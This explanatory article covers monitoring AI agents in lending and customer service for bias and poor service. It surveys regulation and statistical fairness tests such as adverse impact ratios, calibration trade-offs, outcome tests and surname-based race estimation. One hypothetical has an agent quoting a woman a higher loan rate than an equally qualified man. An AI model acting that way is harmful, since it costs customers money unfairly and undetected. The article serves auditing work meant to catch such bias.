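# Monitoring AI agents in financial services for biased decisions and consumer dissatisfaction

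## AI agents in lending and customer service, and what firms must watch for

Monitoring AI agents in financial services means checking whether agents in use treat some groups of customers worse than others or serve customers badly. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to pursue a goal over several steps. It draws on tools and data, and can take actions as well as give answers. Banks, lenders and insurers have begun to use agents to collect documents from applicants, recommend or make credit decisions, answer customers and handle disputes. A firm's compliance staff, a regulator or an outside auditor may want to check these agents. The agent's outputs are the material most often available to all of them. Outputs are whatever reaches the customer or the firm's books, such as a decision, a price, a reason, a message, a refund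 or a referral to an employee. Much of the work is reviewing outputs after they have taken effect.

### From credit scores to agents

Lenders automated credit decisions long before language models existed. A credit score comes from a statistical model with a fixed list of inputs, such as missed payments and the share of available credit in use. The same inputs always give the same score, and an auditor can list everything that could have influenced it. A scripted chatbot is similarly limited because it matches the customer's words to a menu of topics and returns text that an employee wrote in advance.

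Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses "agent" only for systems that work out how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask for human input. Because an agent has no fixed route, more things can influence the outcome, such as a line in a bank statement, the customer's spelling or the order in which two documents arrive. Language models may also give different answers to similar questions when the prompt, context or settings vary. Mills considers this acceptable in drafting but much harder to justify in regulated business, where a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

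Agents can use the older tools rather than replace them. A lending agent may well look up the bank's existing credit score, as an employee would, so a single decision combines a stable calculation with steps that could have gone differently.

### One loan application, three agents

Suppose a self-employed courier asks a large American bank for a $12,000 loan to replace her van, and the bank has divided the work among three AI agents.

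The first agent gathers data. It reads the applicant's form, fetches her credit report, asks for three months of bank statements and enters a monthly income in her file. Her pay arrives in uneven amounts from four delivery companies. The agent counts the pay from three of them but mistakes the fourth company's payments for transfers from a friend, so it enters $2,900 instead of the correct $3,600.

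The second agent assesses risk. It retrieves the bank's credit score for her, which is good. It then divides her monthly debt payments ($1,150 including the new loan) by her recorded income and gets 40%. With her true income, the ratio would have been 32%.

The third agent decides whether to approve the loan. The bank's policy caps the debt-to-income ratio at 36%, so the agent refuses the loan, sends the applicant a notice giving "debts too high in relation to income" as the reason, and closes the file.

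| Agent | Outputs a monitor could record | Steps that appear only in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers data | Each request for documents and its date; the income entered in the file; a withdrawal, if the applicant gives up | Which deposits the agent counted and which it left out |
| Assesses risk | The credit score; the ratio of debt to income; any referral to a human underwriter | The message to the third agent, including any remark about "irregular" earnings |
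| Decides | Approval or refusal; amount and interest rate; the stated reason; the notice itself | The version of the lending policy that the agent looked up |

Two kinds of record appear in the table. A decision log lists cases with their inputs, outputs, dates and system versions. A trace records the steps an agent took to reach an output, including its tool calls and the messages agents pass to one another. A bank can keep a good decision log but no usable traces, and an outside auditor may see only the log.

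Every later step in the courier's case was correct given the income figure. An auditor who tests whether the third agent applied the 36% ceiling evenly will find that it did. But if people who work for several delivery companies at once come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the misreading will lower that group's approval rate, and the cause will be two agents upstream of the decision. A log of only approvals and refusals can also miss people entirely. If the first agent had asked the courier for the same statement three times, she might have given up, and the log would not include her.

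Customer service can follow the same pattern. When a customer disputes a card payment, one agent may interpret the message, another may retrieve the transaction, and a third may issue or refuse a refund. Monitoring would cover the replies, the amount refunded, how long the case took and any transfer to an employee. It would also cover whether the customer came back about the same problem, since closing a case is only weak evidence that the problem was solved.

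### Four levels of delegation

AI agents vary widely in how much they may do without a person, and this matters more for monitoring than the product's label. An agent can have one of four levels of autonomy: it can assist, recommend, act with approval or act alone. Mills uses five levels, which he names after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The first two both correspond to assisting.

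An assisting agent might suggest replies to an employee during a live call. A recommending agent might propose decisions on small-business loans while underwriters guide the unusual cases. At the third level, the agent prepares an application or a transfer and a person authorises it. An agent that acts alone might resolve entire service requests, including choosing the remedy, while employees look at quality checks and complaints afterwards.

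At the middle two levels, a monitor needs a record of both the agent's proposal and what the person did with it. A monitor that sees only the final decision can't tell whether an underwriter accepted a biased recommendation without proper scrutiny or overrode a sound one for bad reasons. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the system. Once an agent acts alone, people oversee it by setting limits beforehand and reviewing outcomes afterwards.

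Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible work first and to keep human approval for cases such as complex complaints and disputed transactions. Reversibility is a sensible test, but it depends as much on the customer's position as on the type of action. A bank can correct a wrongly refused refund within a week, but an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house, whatever the bank does later.

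### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

The most recent British figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth AI survey with the FCA. Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report of 13 November. The data are self-reported, and about 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms.

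Other counts are lower, partly because they measure different things. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report from July, covers pilots, which may reach few customers or none. Mills combines pilots with live use and reports that more than half of industry respondents were piloting or using agents, with most deployments limited in scope and under human oversight. For AI of every kind, he relies on the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached the more advanced stages. Customer support was the most common customer-facing use, at 74%. However, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* shows that most uses were in back-office functions such as software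 engineering and data management.

These numbers are all rough. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about banks' claims of adoption, because the industry lacks both a clear definition and a way to measure the return. Mills similarly complains that vendors now use the word "agentic" for older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy. The safest reading is that most sizeable firms had an agent running somewhere by late 2026, but very few let one decide important matters alone.

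The second finding offers limited reassurance because Mills separates autonomy from automation. If a bank already used credit scores to approve loans automatically, adding an agent doesn't change the human role, so the bank may report little new autonomy even though no employee looks at individual decisions. The surveys also count firms rather than customers, so they don't show how many people receive decisions that no employee has read.

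The British survey also found that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank in that position may be unable to inspect the model it uses, but it can still monitor the model by recording and testing its outputs.

### Bias, dissatisfaction and harm

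The law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Both concern protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of that characteristic or a stand-in for it. For example, an agent might quote a higher rate because of an applicant's surname, with all else equal. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, a bank that ignored all income from second jobs would apply the same rule to everyone, but might exclude far more applicants from one group. To justify the rule, the bank would have to show that it serves a legitimate purpose, for instance because such income is a poor predictor of repayment.

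A gap between groups is therefore evidence of a problem, but it does not by itself establish discrimination. The gap in the courier's case would come from an error, which no business purpose could justify, while an equally wide gap in another case might reflect real differences in debt.

Dissatisfaction is a customer's negative judgement of a decision or service, whether or not the customer voices it. A complaint is dissatisfaction that the customer expresses to the firm or an outside body. Harm is a customer's loss of something valuable, such as money, time, access to credit or an opportunity, and the customer may not know it has occurred.

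Biased decisions and consumer dissatisfaction can easily occur separately. Suppose an agent offers a woman $10,000 over three years at 14%. The offer arrives within two minutes, the messages are courteous, and she gives the service the top rating. A man with the same finances is offered the same loan at 11%. She will pay about $520 more than he does, but she never sees his offer, so she doesn't know she has a reason to complain. On the same day, the agent refuses another applicant because his existing debts already take up most of his income. It has his figures right, applies the same rule it applies to everyone and tells him the true reason. He is furious and files a complaint. A monitor that relied on satisfaction scores and complaints would flag the second case and miss the first. Statistics on lending decisions, meanwhile, would not identify a customer whom an agent had repeatedly failed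 to help with a lost card.

### American law on credit discrimination

The central US statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. ECOA forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, from the application to servicing and collection. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, but the position on disparate impact changed in 2026.

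For decades Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if it could not justify a practice that had a discriminatory effect. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in line with other federal agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

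Two lawsuits contest the change. Fair-housing and community groups filed the first in Washington on 27 May, together with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for bias. They argue that ECOA permits disparate-impact claims, so the bureau had no authority to abolish them; the bureau reads the statute as banning only intentional discrimination. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and briefing runs to 12 January 2027. The blog's contributors expect appeals and think the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration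 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs jointly with the Legal Defense Fund. The revised rule applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside.

National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* concludes that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. This slightly overstates both the old requirement and the effect of the change. Regulation B encouraged testing mainly by exposing lenders to liability, and the amendment changes only Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act is a separate statute that covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. States also have their own discrimination laws. Testing also remains the practical way to discover disparate treatment by an agent. An agent can quote the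 woman 14% because of her sex without any employee having chosen to do so, and a bank that never compares its offers will not find out.

Lenders must still explain refusals after the amendment. A lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant and give the specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on how this duty applies to credit decisions that rest on complex algorithms. The bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the duty remains in place. For the courier, the stated reason, "debts too high in relation to income", is the only clue that might lead her to ask what income the bank had used.

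### British and European duties

British regulators focus first on outcomes for consumers. Under the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules for firms that serve retail customers, a firm must not cause its customers harm that it could have foreseen. It must also keep them properly informed and help them work towards their own financial goals. The duty therefore covers bad service even when no discrimination is involved, such as poor support for a customer who has lost a card.

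The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, applies existing duties to agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, summarises its main points. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system, whether they built it or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own agents, by establishing what the customer has consented to and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. The requirement to show understanding is the hardest to meet for a firm that relies on a supplier's assurances. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from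 supervisory work.

The European Union regulates AI by type of use. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* explains that Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. That description covers an agent that assesses loan applicants but not one that only answers questions about a lost card. High-risk systems are subject to requirements that include record-keeping and human oversight.

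Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also extend the legal basis under data-protection law for processing personal data to detect bias. This is directly useful to monitors, because a lender needs some information about who belongs to which group to compare how it treats them.

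### The gap in American model-risk guidance

Bank supervisors also have guidance on how banks should manage the risk that their models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 version on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the other two federal bank regulators, chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes practices that would also be useful for monitoring AI agents: validating a model before first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to check it as products, customers and market conditions change.

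A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the ground that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance through its own risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore does not read the footnote as an exemption, since the general expectations for bank risk management still apply to agents. The firm also reports that the regulators plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI. The exclusion also matters less than it might appear to, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers.

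Still, the guidance's scope is odd. In the courier's application, it would cover the credit score, which was sound, but not the agent that misread her bank statements. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so it would not cover the division that turned the misreading into a refusal.

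## What records of decisions can show about bias

The simplest evidence of bias comes from comparing how often an agent approves applicants from different groups. An auditor with a decision log can do the arithmetic in minutes, but interpreting the result takes much longer. Different measures applied to the same log can give conflicting results, and most logs don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid or which group each applicant belongs to.

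### Five measures of a gap

Suppose a lender's log covers 10,000 applications for personal loans, with a risk band for each applicant.

| Risk band | Applicants in group A | Approved in A | Applicants in group B | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 4,200 (84%) | 875 | 735 (84%) |
| High | 3,000 | 600 (20%) | 1,125 | 225 (20%) |
| All | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 2,000 | 960 (48%) |

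Two of the measures below also require repayment data. Assume for now that 96% of low-risk applicants and 80% of high-risk applicants in both groups would repay, and that the auditor knows this even for people the agent refused.

The **adverse impact ratio** is B's approval rate divided by A's, which here is 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. Since 1978, American employment guidelines have treated a ratio below four-fifths as a rough sign of adverse impact, so this example is exactly at the threshold. Lenders often use the same threshold, although credit law doesn't set one.

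The **difference in approval rates** is A's approval rate minus B's, which here is 12 percentage points. When a lender approves nearly everyone, both the ratio and the difference can make a disparity look small. If an agent approves 98% of A and 95% of B, the ratio is 0.97 and the difference is only 3 points, but the agent refuses B's applicants two and a half times as often as A's.

The **gap after controlling for risk** is A's approval rate minus B's within each risk band, averaged across the bands and weighted by each band's share of applicants. Here it is zero, because the agent approves 84% of both groups in the low-risk band and 20% of both in the high-risk band. The ratio of 0.80 arises entirely because 62.5% of A's applicants are in the low-risk band but only 43.75% of B's. Analysts who control for more variables usually run a regression, which follows the same logic.

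The **difference in true positive rates** is P(approved, given A and would repay) − P(approved, given B and would repay). The agent approves 62.7% of the people in A who would repay (4,512 of 7,200) and 50.9% of those in B (about 886 of 1,740), a gap of 12 percentage points. Kallus, Mao and Zhou interpret this measure as unequal opportunity for equally qualified people in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019).

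**Calibration by group** requires that P(repays, given score s and A) = P(repays, given score s and B) for every score s. The example satisfies this because it assumes that each band has the same repayment rate in both groups.

An honest analyst could therefore report a 12-point gap or no gap from the same 10,000 cases. Which figure matters depends partly on the legal claim. A disparate impact claim usually starts with a low adverse impact ratio, while a gap between applicants of equal risk can be evidence of disparate treatment.

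### Refunds, waiting times and referrals

The same comparisons work for customer service once the auditor has chosen what counts as a good outcome.

| Outcome | Simple comparison by group | Comparison among similar cases | Errors among customers with a good claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of a disputed payment | Share of disputes refunded | The same share, among disputes of one type and size | Share of valid claims refused |
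| Waiting time | Median wait, and share waiting over an hour | The same figures, for one type of problem and time of day | Share of urgent cases, such as stolen cards, that waited over an hour |
| Referral to a person | Share of conversations referred | The same share, among customers with one type of problem | Share of customers who needed a person and never reached one |

Calibration applies wherever the agent scores cases. If it rates a set of disputes as 30% likely to be fraudulent, about 30% of the disputes from each group should turn out to be fraudulent.

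Median waiting times can hide differences between groups. Two groups can have the same median wait of two minutes while 4% of one and 12% of the other wait more than an hour. Customers who give up have no finishing time, so an analyst who drops their cases may find that the worst-served group has the shortest waits. Referring a customer to an employee helps her if the agent can't, but burdens her if she must repeat her story and wait another day for a refund that other customers get at once. The auditor therefore has to look at what followed the referrals before judging a high referral rate as good or bad.

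Mistaken refusals are easier to detect in customer service than in lending. A bank can ask employees to re-examine a random sample of refused refunds and find out which claims were valid, but it can't learn from a refused borrower's file whether they would have repaid.

### Why equal approval within risk bands does not rule out bias

A lender questioned about the ratio of 0.80 would say that the agent treats everyone in a risk band alike and that B's applicants are riskier. That defence depends on the bands measuring risk accurately.

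Suppose the agent that gathers data misreads the income of people who work for several companies, as it did with the courier, and that 250 applicants in B are in the high-risk band only for this reason. B then has 1,125 low-risk applicants, rather than the 875 recorded. The agent approved 735 of the 875 it placed correctly and 50 (20%) of the 250 it misplaced, so its true approval rate for low-risk applicants in B is 785 out of 1,125, or 69.8%, against 84% in A. The log is the same as before and the gap within recorded bands is still zero, but B's applicants received 160 fewer loans because of the error. Without it, the adverse impact ratio would have been 0.93.

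An analyst who controls for a variable that is itself affected by bias removes part of the gap she set out to measure. Statisticians call this included-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), as its title suggests, addresses both this error and its opposite, omitted-variable bias. If the lender legitimately considered applicants' savings but the log omits them, the analyst may find a gap between applicants who look alike in the log but had different savings.

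Tainted variables are a greater danger with AI agents than with a credit score, because agents produce many of the variables in the log. An earlier agent may have produced the income figure, the employment category or a note that earnings are "irregular". An auditor should therefore control first for information from outside the system, such as the credit report, and then add the agents' variables one at a time. If the gap disappears only when she adds the income that the agent extracted, she should check that extraction by hand.

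Repayment data provide another check. In the misreading scenario, B's borrowers from the high-risk band would repay 83.6% of the time and A's 80%, because some of B's borrowers were wrongly placed in it. This gap is a failure of calibration, and it correctly suggests that B's risk was overestimated. But with only 225 loans to B, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Even perfectly calibrated scores, which correspond to the same default rate in each group, can discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a hypothetical lender in a city where Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with higher default rates. If the lender scores people by zip code alone, its scores will be calibrated for both groups, but a Black applicant with an excellent record will still get a poor score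 if she lives in one of those zip codes. Merging detailed scores into a few broad bands can have the same effect, because low-risk applicants are then judged by their band's average. A calibration check therefore can't show whether a lender ignored information that would have helped one group.

### Calibration and equal error rates conflict

In the original example, with no misreading, the bands are calibrated and the agent treats both groups alike within each band. It still approves 63% of A's good payers but only 51% of B's, because more of B's good payers are in the high-risk band (52%, compared with 33% of A's). The agent refuses most people in that band, whether or not they would repay.

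Redesigning the bands would not fully remove this tension. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each would repay. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default also have the same average score in both groups. Coming close to meeting all three requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

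Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no classifications. Her subject was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the score wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, while the company behind it replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both. Chouldechova showed that both findings follow from different rates of reoffending, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data. In lending terms, her equation is:

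FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that would default. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good payers whom it refuses.

Suppose 10% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B would default. In both groups, the lender approves 40% of the applicants who would default, and half of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted. It then refuses 6.7% of the applicants in A who would have repaid, and 15% of those in B. To equalise those two rates, the lender would have to let the groups differ in either the share of defaulters it approves or the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

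Regulators therefore can't sensibly require calibration and equal error rates at once. A firm should choose its main measure before it sees the results, since it could otherwise report whichever looks best. The theorem is not a justification for every gap, because error rates come closer together as predictions improve. A lender that found a better way to recognise good payers among B's high-risk applicants could narrow the gap without giving up calibration.

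### Repayment is visible only for approved applicants

Measuring calibration or true positive rates requires knowing who would repay, but a lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approved. This is called the selective labels problem. In the example, the lender would have no repayment data for 3,200 applicants in A and 1,040 in B. In the high-risk band, it would have data for only one applicant in five, and those applicants may not be typical of the band if the agent relied on information missing from the log.

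The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957, compares repayment rates among approved applicants only. Becker argued that if a lender applies the same standard to everyone, its borrowers should repay at the same rate in every group, even if one group is riskier overall. If group B's borrowers repay more often than group A's, the lender has probably held group B's applicants to a higher standard.

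The outcome test can mislead because Becker's argument applies to borrowers who only just qualified, while a repayment rate averages over everyone the lender approved. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group. One group has more applicants far above the threshold, so 71% of its borrowers repay, compared with 64% of the other group's. An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the lender held the first group to a higher standard.

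The difficulty becomes worse when groups differ in their spread of risk. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show this with police searches, where a lower threshold of suspicion means harsher treatment. They construct two situations that produce identical records. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%. In the first situation, police search red drivers at 30% suspicion and blue drivers at 35%, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the blue threshold is 25%, so the police discriminate against blue drivers. The records match because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart in the second situation. This could matter for lenders when one group has long credit histories and another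 has thin ones.

Simoiu and colleagues' remedy is the threshold test, a statistical model that estimates each group's spread of risk and its threshold together. They fitted it to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 North Carolina police departments, using differences between departments to separate thresholds from risk. A bank that runs one agent everywhere has no departments to compare, though it might compare products or regions. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates depend on the exact form of the model, and *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias* adds that few practitioners have the statistical training to run the test properly.

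Gaebler and Goel propose a much simpler test, which infers discrimination against B only if B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among borrowers. Under a single standard, B would not have a higher repayment rate if it were the riskier group, or a lower approval rate if it were the safer one, so seeing both implies a stricter standard for B. The proof requires that B's share of applicants steadily rise, or steadily fall, as the estimated chance of repayment increases. This condition held approximately in data from an online lender and three other settings, although the lender's data again covered repayment only for people with loans. The test can fail when the condition does not hold. In one constructed case, a lender uses the same threshold for everyone, but the group with the wider spread of risk has a lower approval rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate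 (67% against 62%).

The combined test is good at avoiding false accusations, but this also makes it likely to miss modest problems. In the loan example, A's borrowers repay 94.0% of the time and B's 92.3%, so the test gives no evidence of discrimination. With the 250 misread incomes, B's rate rises to 93.1%, which is still below A's, so the test would miss an error that denied B's applicants 160 loans.

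### Randomised approvals and bounds

A lender can learn about refused applicants by approving some of them at random and seeing who repays. If it marks these loans in the log, their repayment rate is an unbiased estimate for everyone who had the same chance of selection. Cost limits how many of these loans a lender can make. Approving 5% of the refusals in the example would mean 212 extra loans, but only 52 would go to B, enough to estimate B's repayment rate to within about 11 percentage points either way. Default also hurts the borrower, so a responsible lender would restrict the experiment to small loans and to people just below the usual standard, and the results would then apply only to people like them.

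Differences in strictness between decision-makers can substitute for a deliberate experiment. Gaebler and Goel describe research that relies on the near-random assignment of cases to different officials. A lenient official approves people whom a strict one would refuse, so researchers can observe their outcomes. The method requires random assignment and a record of who decided each case, which human institutions often lack. A bank testing two versions of an agent could easily provide both by assigning applications to the versions at random and logging which version decided each one.

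An auditor with neither kind of data can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that a measure could take. Without assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants might have repaid, so the gap in true positive rates in the example could lie anywhere from 42 points in B's favour to 54 points in A's. That range is too wide to be useful. If the auditor assumes that refused applicants would repay no more often than approved applicants in the same band and group, and at most 10 points less often, the gap lies between 8.5 and 14.7 points in A's favour. She can then defend the claim that a gap exists, and critics can see which assumption to challenge.

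### Estimating race from a surname and an address

All of these measures require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. American lenders must collect race and ethnicity for mortgages, but Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants for car loans, credit cards and other non-mortgage products. Auditors usually fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for group r, surname s and area g:

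P(r given s, g) = [P(r given s) × P(g given r)] ÷ [the sum of the same product over all groups]

Census tables show the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the share of each racial group that lives in a given neighbourhood. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that her neighbourhood is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that she is Black is (0.5 × 10) ÷ (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 83%. This calculation is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues note that this assumption often fails, for instance when relatives who share a surname live near each other. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

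The CFPB used BISG estimates in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans in 2013. The resulting controversy prompted much of the research on the method's errors.

The method is more accurate for some people than for others. Xin and colleagues compared BIFSG with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, assigning each voter to the most probable group. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black, and the method labelled about a third of Black voters as white. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which adapts BISG for LinkedIn's members, cites evidence that it performs worse for younger people, possibly because the census data are old. It also notes criticism that the usual six categories are too narrow to reveal groups with distinct problems.

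*ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census table of surnames with lists of names from each group. The method matched standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon. It could help auditors in countries that publish no table of surnames by ethnicity.

### How estimated race distorts a gap

Errors in estimated race would matter less if they were random, since they would mostly shrink the measured gap between groups. But the names and addresses used to estimate race are also related to income, which affects lending, so the errors can exaggerate the gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods. A lender approves everyone in the rich one, which has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and refuses everyone in the poor one, which has 30 from A and 70 from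 B. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

The auditor can use weighting to avoid assigning each person entirely to one group. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and the measured gap is exactly 40 points. Weighting works here because the lender treats neighbours from both groups alike. If it favoured A's applicants over their neighbours in B, weighting would spread that advantage across both groups and understate the gap. Weighting is therefore least reliable when the lender discriminates between people with similar names and addresses, which may be the bias the auditor is looking for.

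Chen and colleagues found both errors in about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where the applicants' true race was known. Hard assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The overstatement also varied with the probability required to assign an applicant to a group. Raising that cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The data contained no surnames, so the test used location alone, and BISG might have done somewhat better.

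Errors in estimating race can also overstate the gap for one group and understate it for another in the same dataset. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was estimated. For Asian voters, using estimated race reduced the gap from $2.04 to $1.77. The study's design probably exaggerates the overestimate for Black voters, because it assigns the same premium to everyone of the same age and sex in a zip code, so errors related to neighbourhood have an unusually strong effect.

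Newer estimators try to remove the distortion. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) regresses approvals on the race probabilities themselves. The researchers tested this on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023, for which the true adverse impact ratio between Black and white applicants was 0.869. Weighting overestimated the ratio by about 0.11, making the lenders look closer to parity than they were. The regression was off by about 0.02 after the researchers also adjusted for applicants' high incomes. The adjustment matters because BISG normally starts from the whole local population, which was 45% Hispanic, while only 17% of the applicants were. The public data lacked surnames, so the researchers generated them at random in a way that met one of the method's main assumptions. The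 improvement could well be smaller with real surnames.

The assumption is that surname and address affect approval only through race. BIRDiE, a related Bayesian method, requires a weaker assumption, that surname is unrelated to approval among people of the same race and area. *ℓBISG* uses BIRDiE to estimate gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) instead improves the race predictions with more information about each person before measuring gaps.

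The assumption about surnames is less likely to hold for AI agents. A conventional credit score has no access to the applicant's name, but a language model that reads her bank statements does. If the model responds to the name itself, it may treat a Black applicant with a distinctively Black surname worse than a Black applicant called Smith. The regression would then tend to overstate the average gap between Black and white applicants, although the discrimination it detected would be real. Paired tests, which change only the name, are better at measuring the effect of the name.

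### Bounds when group membership is unknown

Kallus and colleagues ask what an auditor can conclude without any such assumption. For each combination of surname and address, she knows the share of people who belong to group B (q) and the share the lender approved (r), but not the share who are both in B and approved. That share must be at least the larger of 0 and q + r − 1, and at most the smaller of q and r.

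In a neighbourhood where 30% of applicants belong to group B and the lender approves 60% of all applicants, the overlap (the share of applicants who both belong to B and were approved) could be anything from 0 to 30%, so B's approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 90% of applicants belong to B and the lender still approves 60%, the overlap must be between 50% and 60%, so B's approval rate is between 56% and 67%. Adding up the extremes across all neighbourhoods gives the full range of possible gaps in approval rates between the groups. Kallus and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range without further data or assumptions, however many cases the log contains. Any single figure for the gap therefore relies on an assumption about the overlap, even if the auditor doesn't state it.

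The ranges can be too wide to show whether a gap exists. Using 14,903 mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues estimated race from county, income or both. Every range contained both zero and the true gap between a racial group and everyone else. Adding income to county barely helped. County predicts race poorly, and surnames with exact addresses would do better, especially in segregated cities. In a medical example, where genetic data predicted race much more accurately, some ranges excluded zero.

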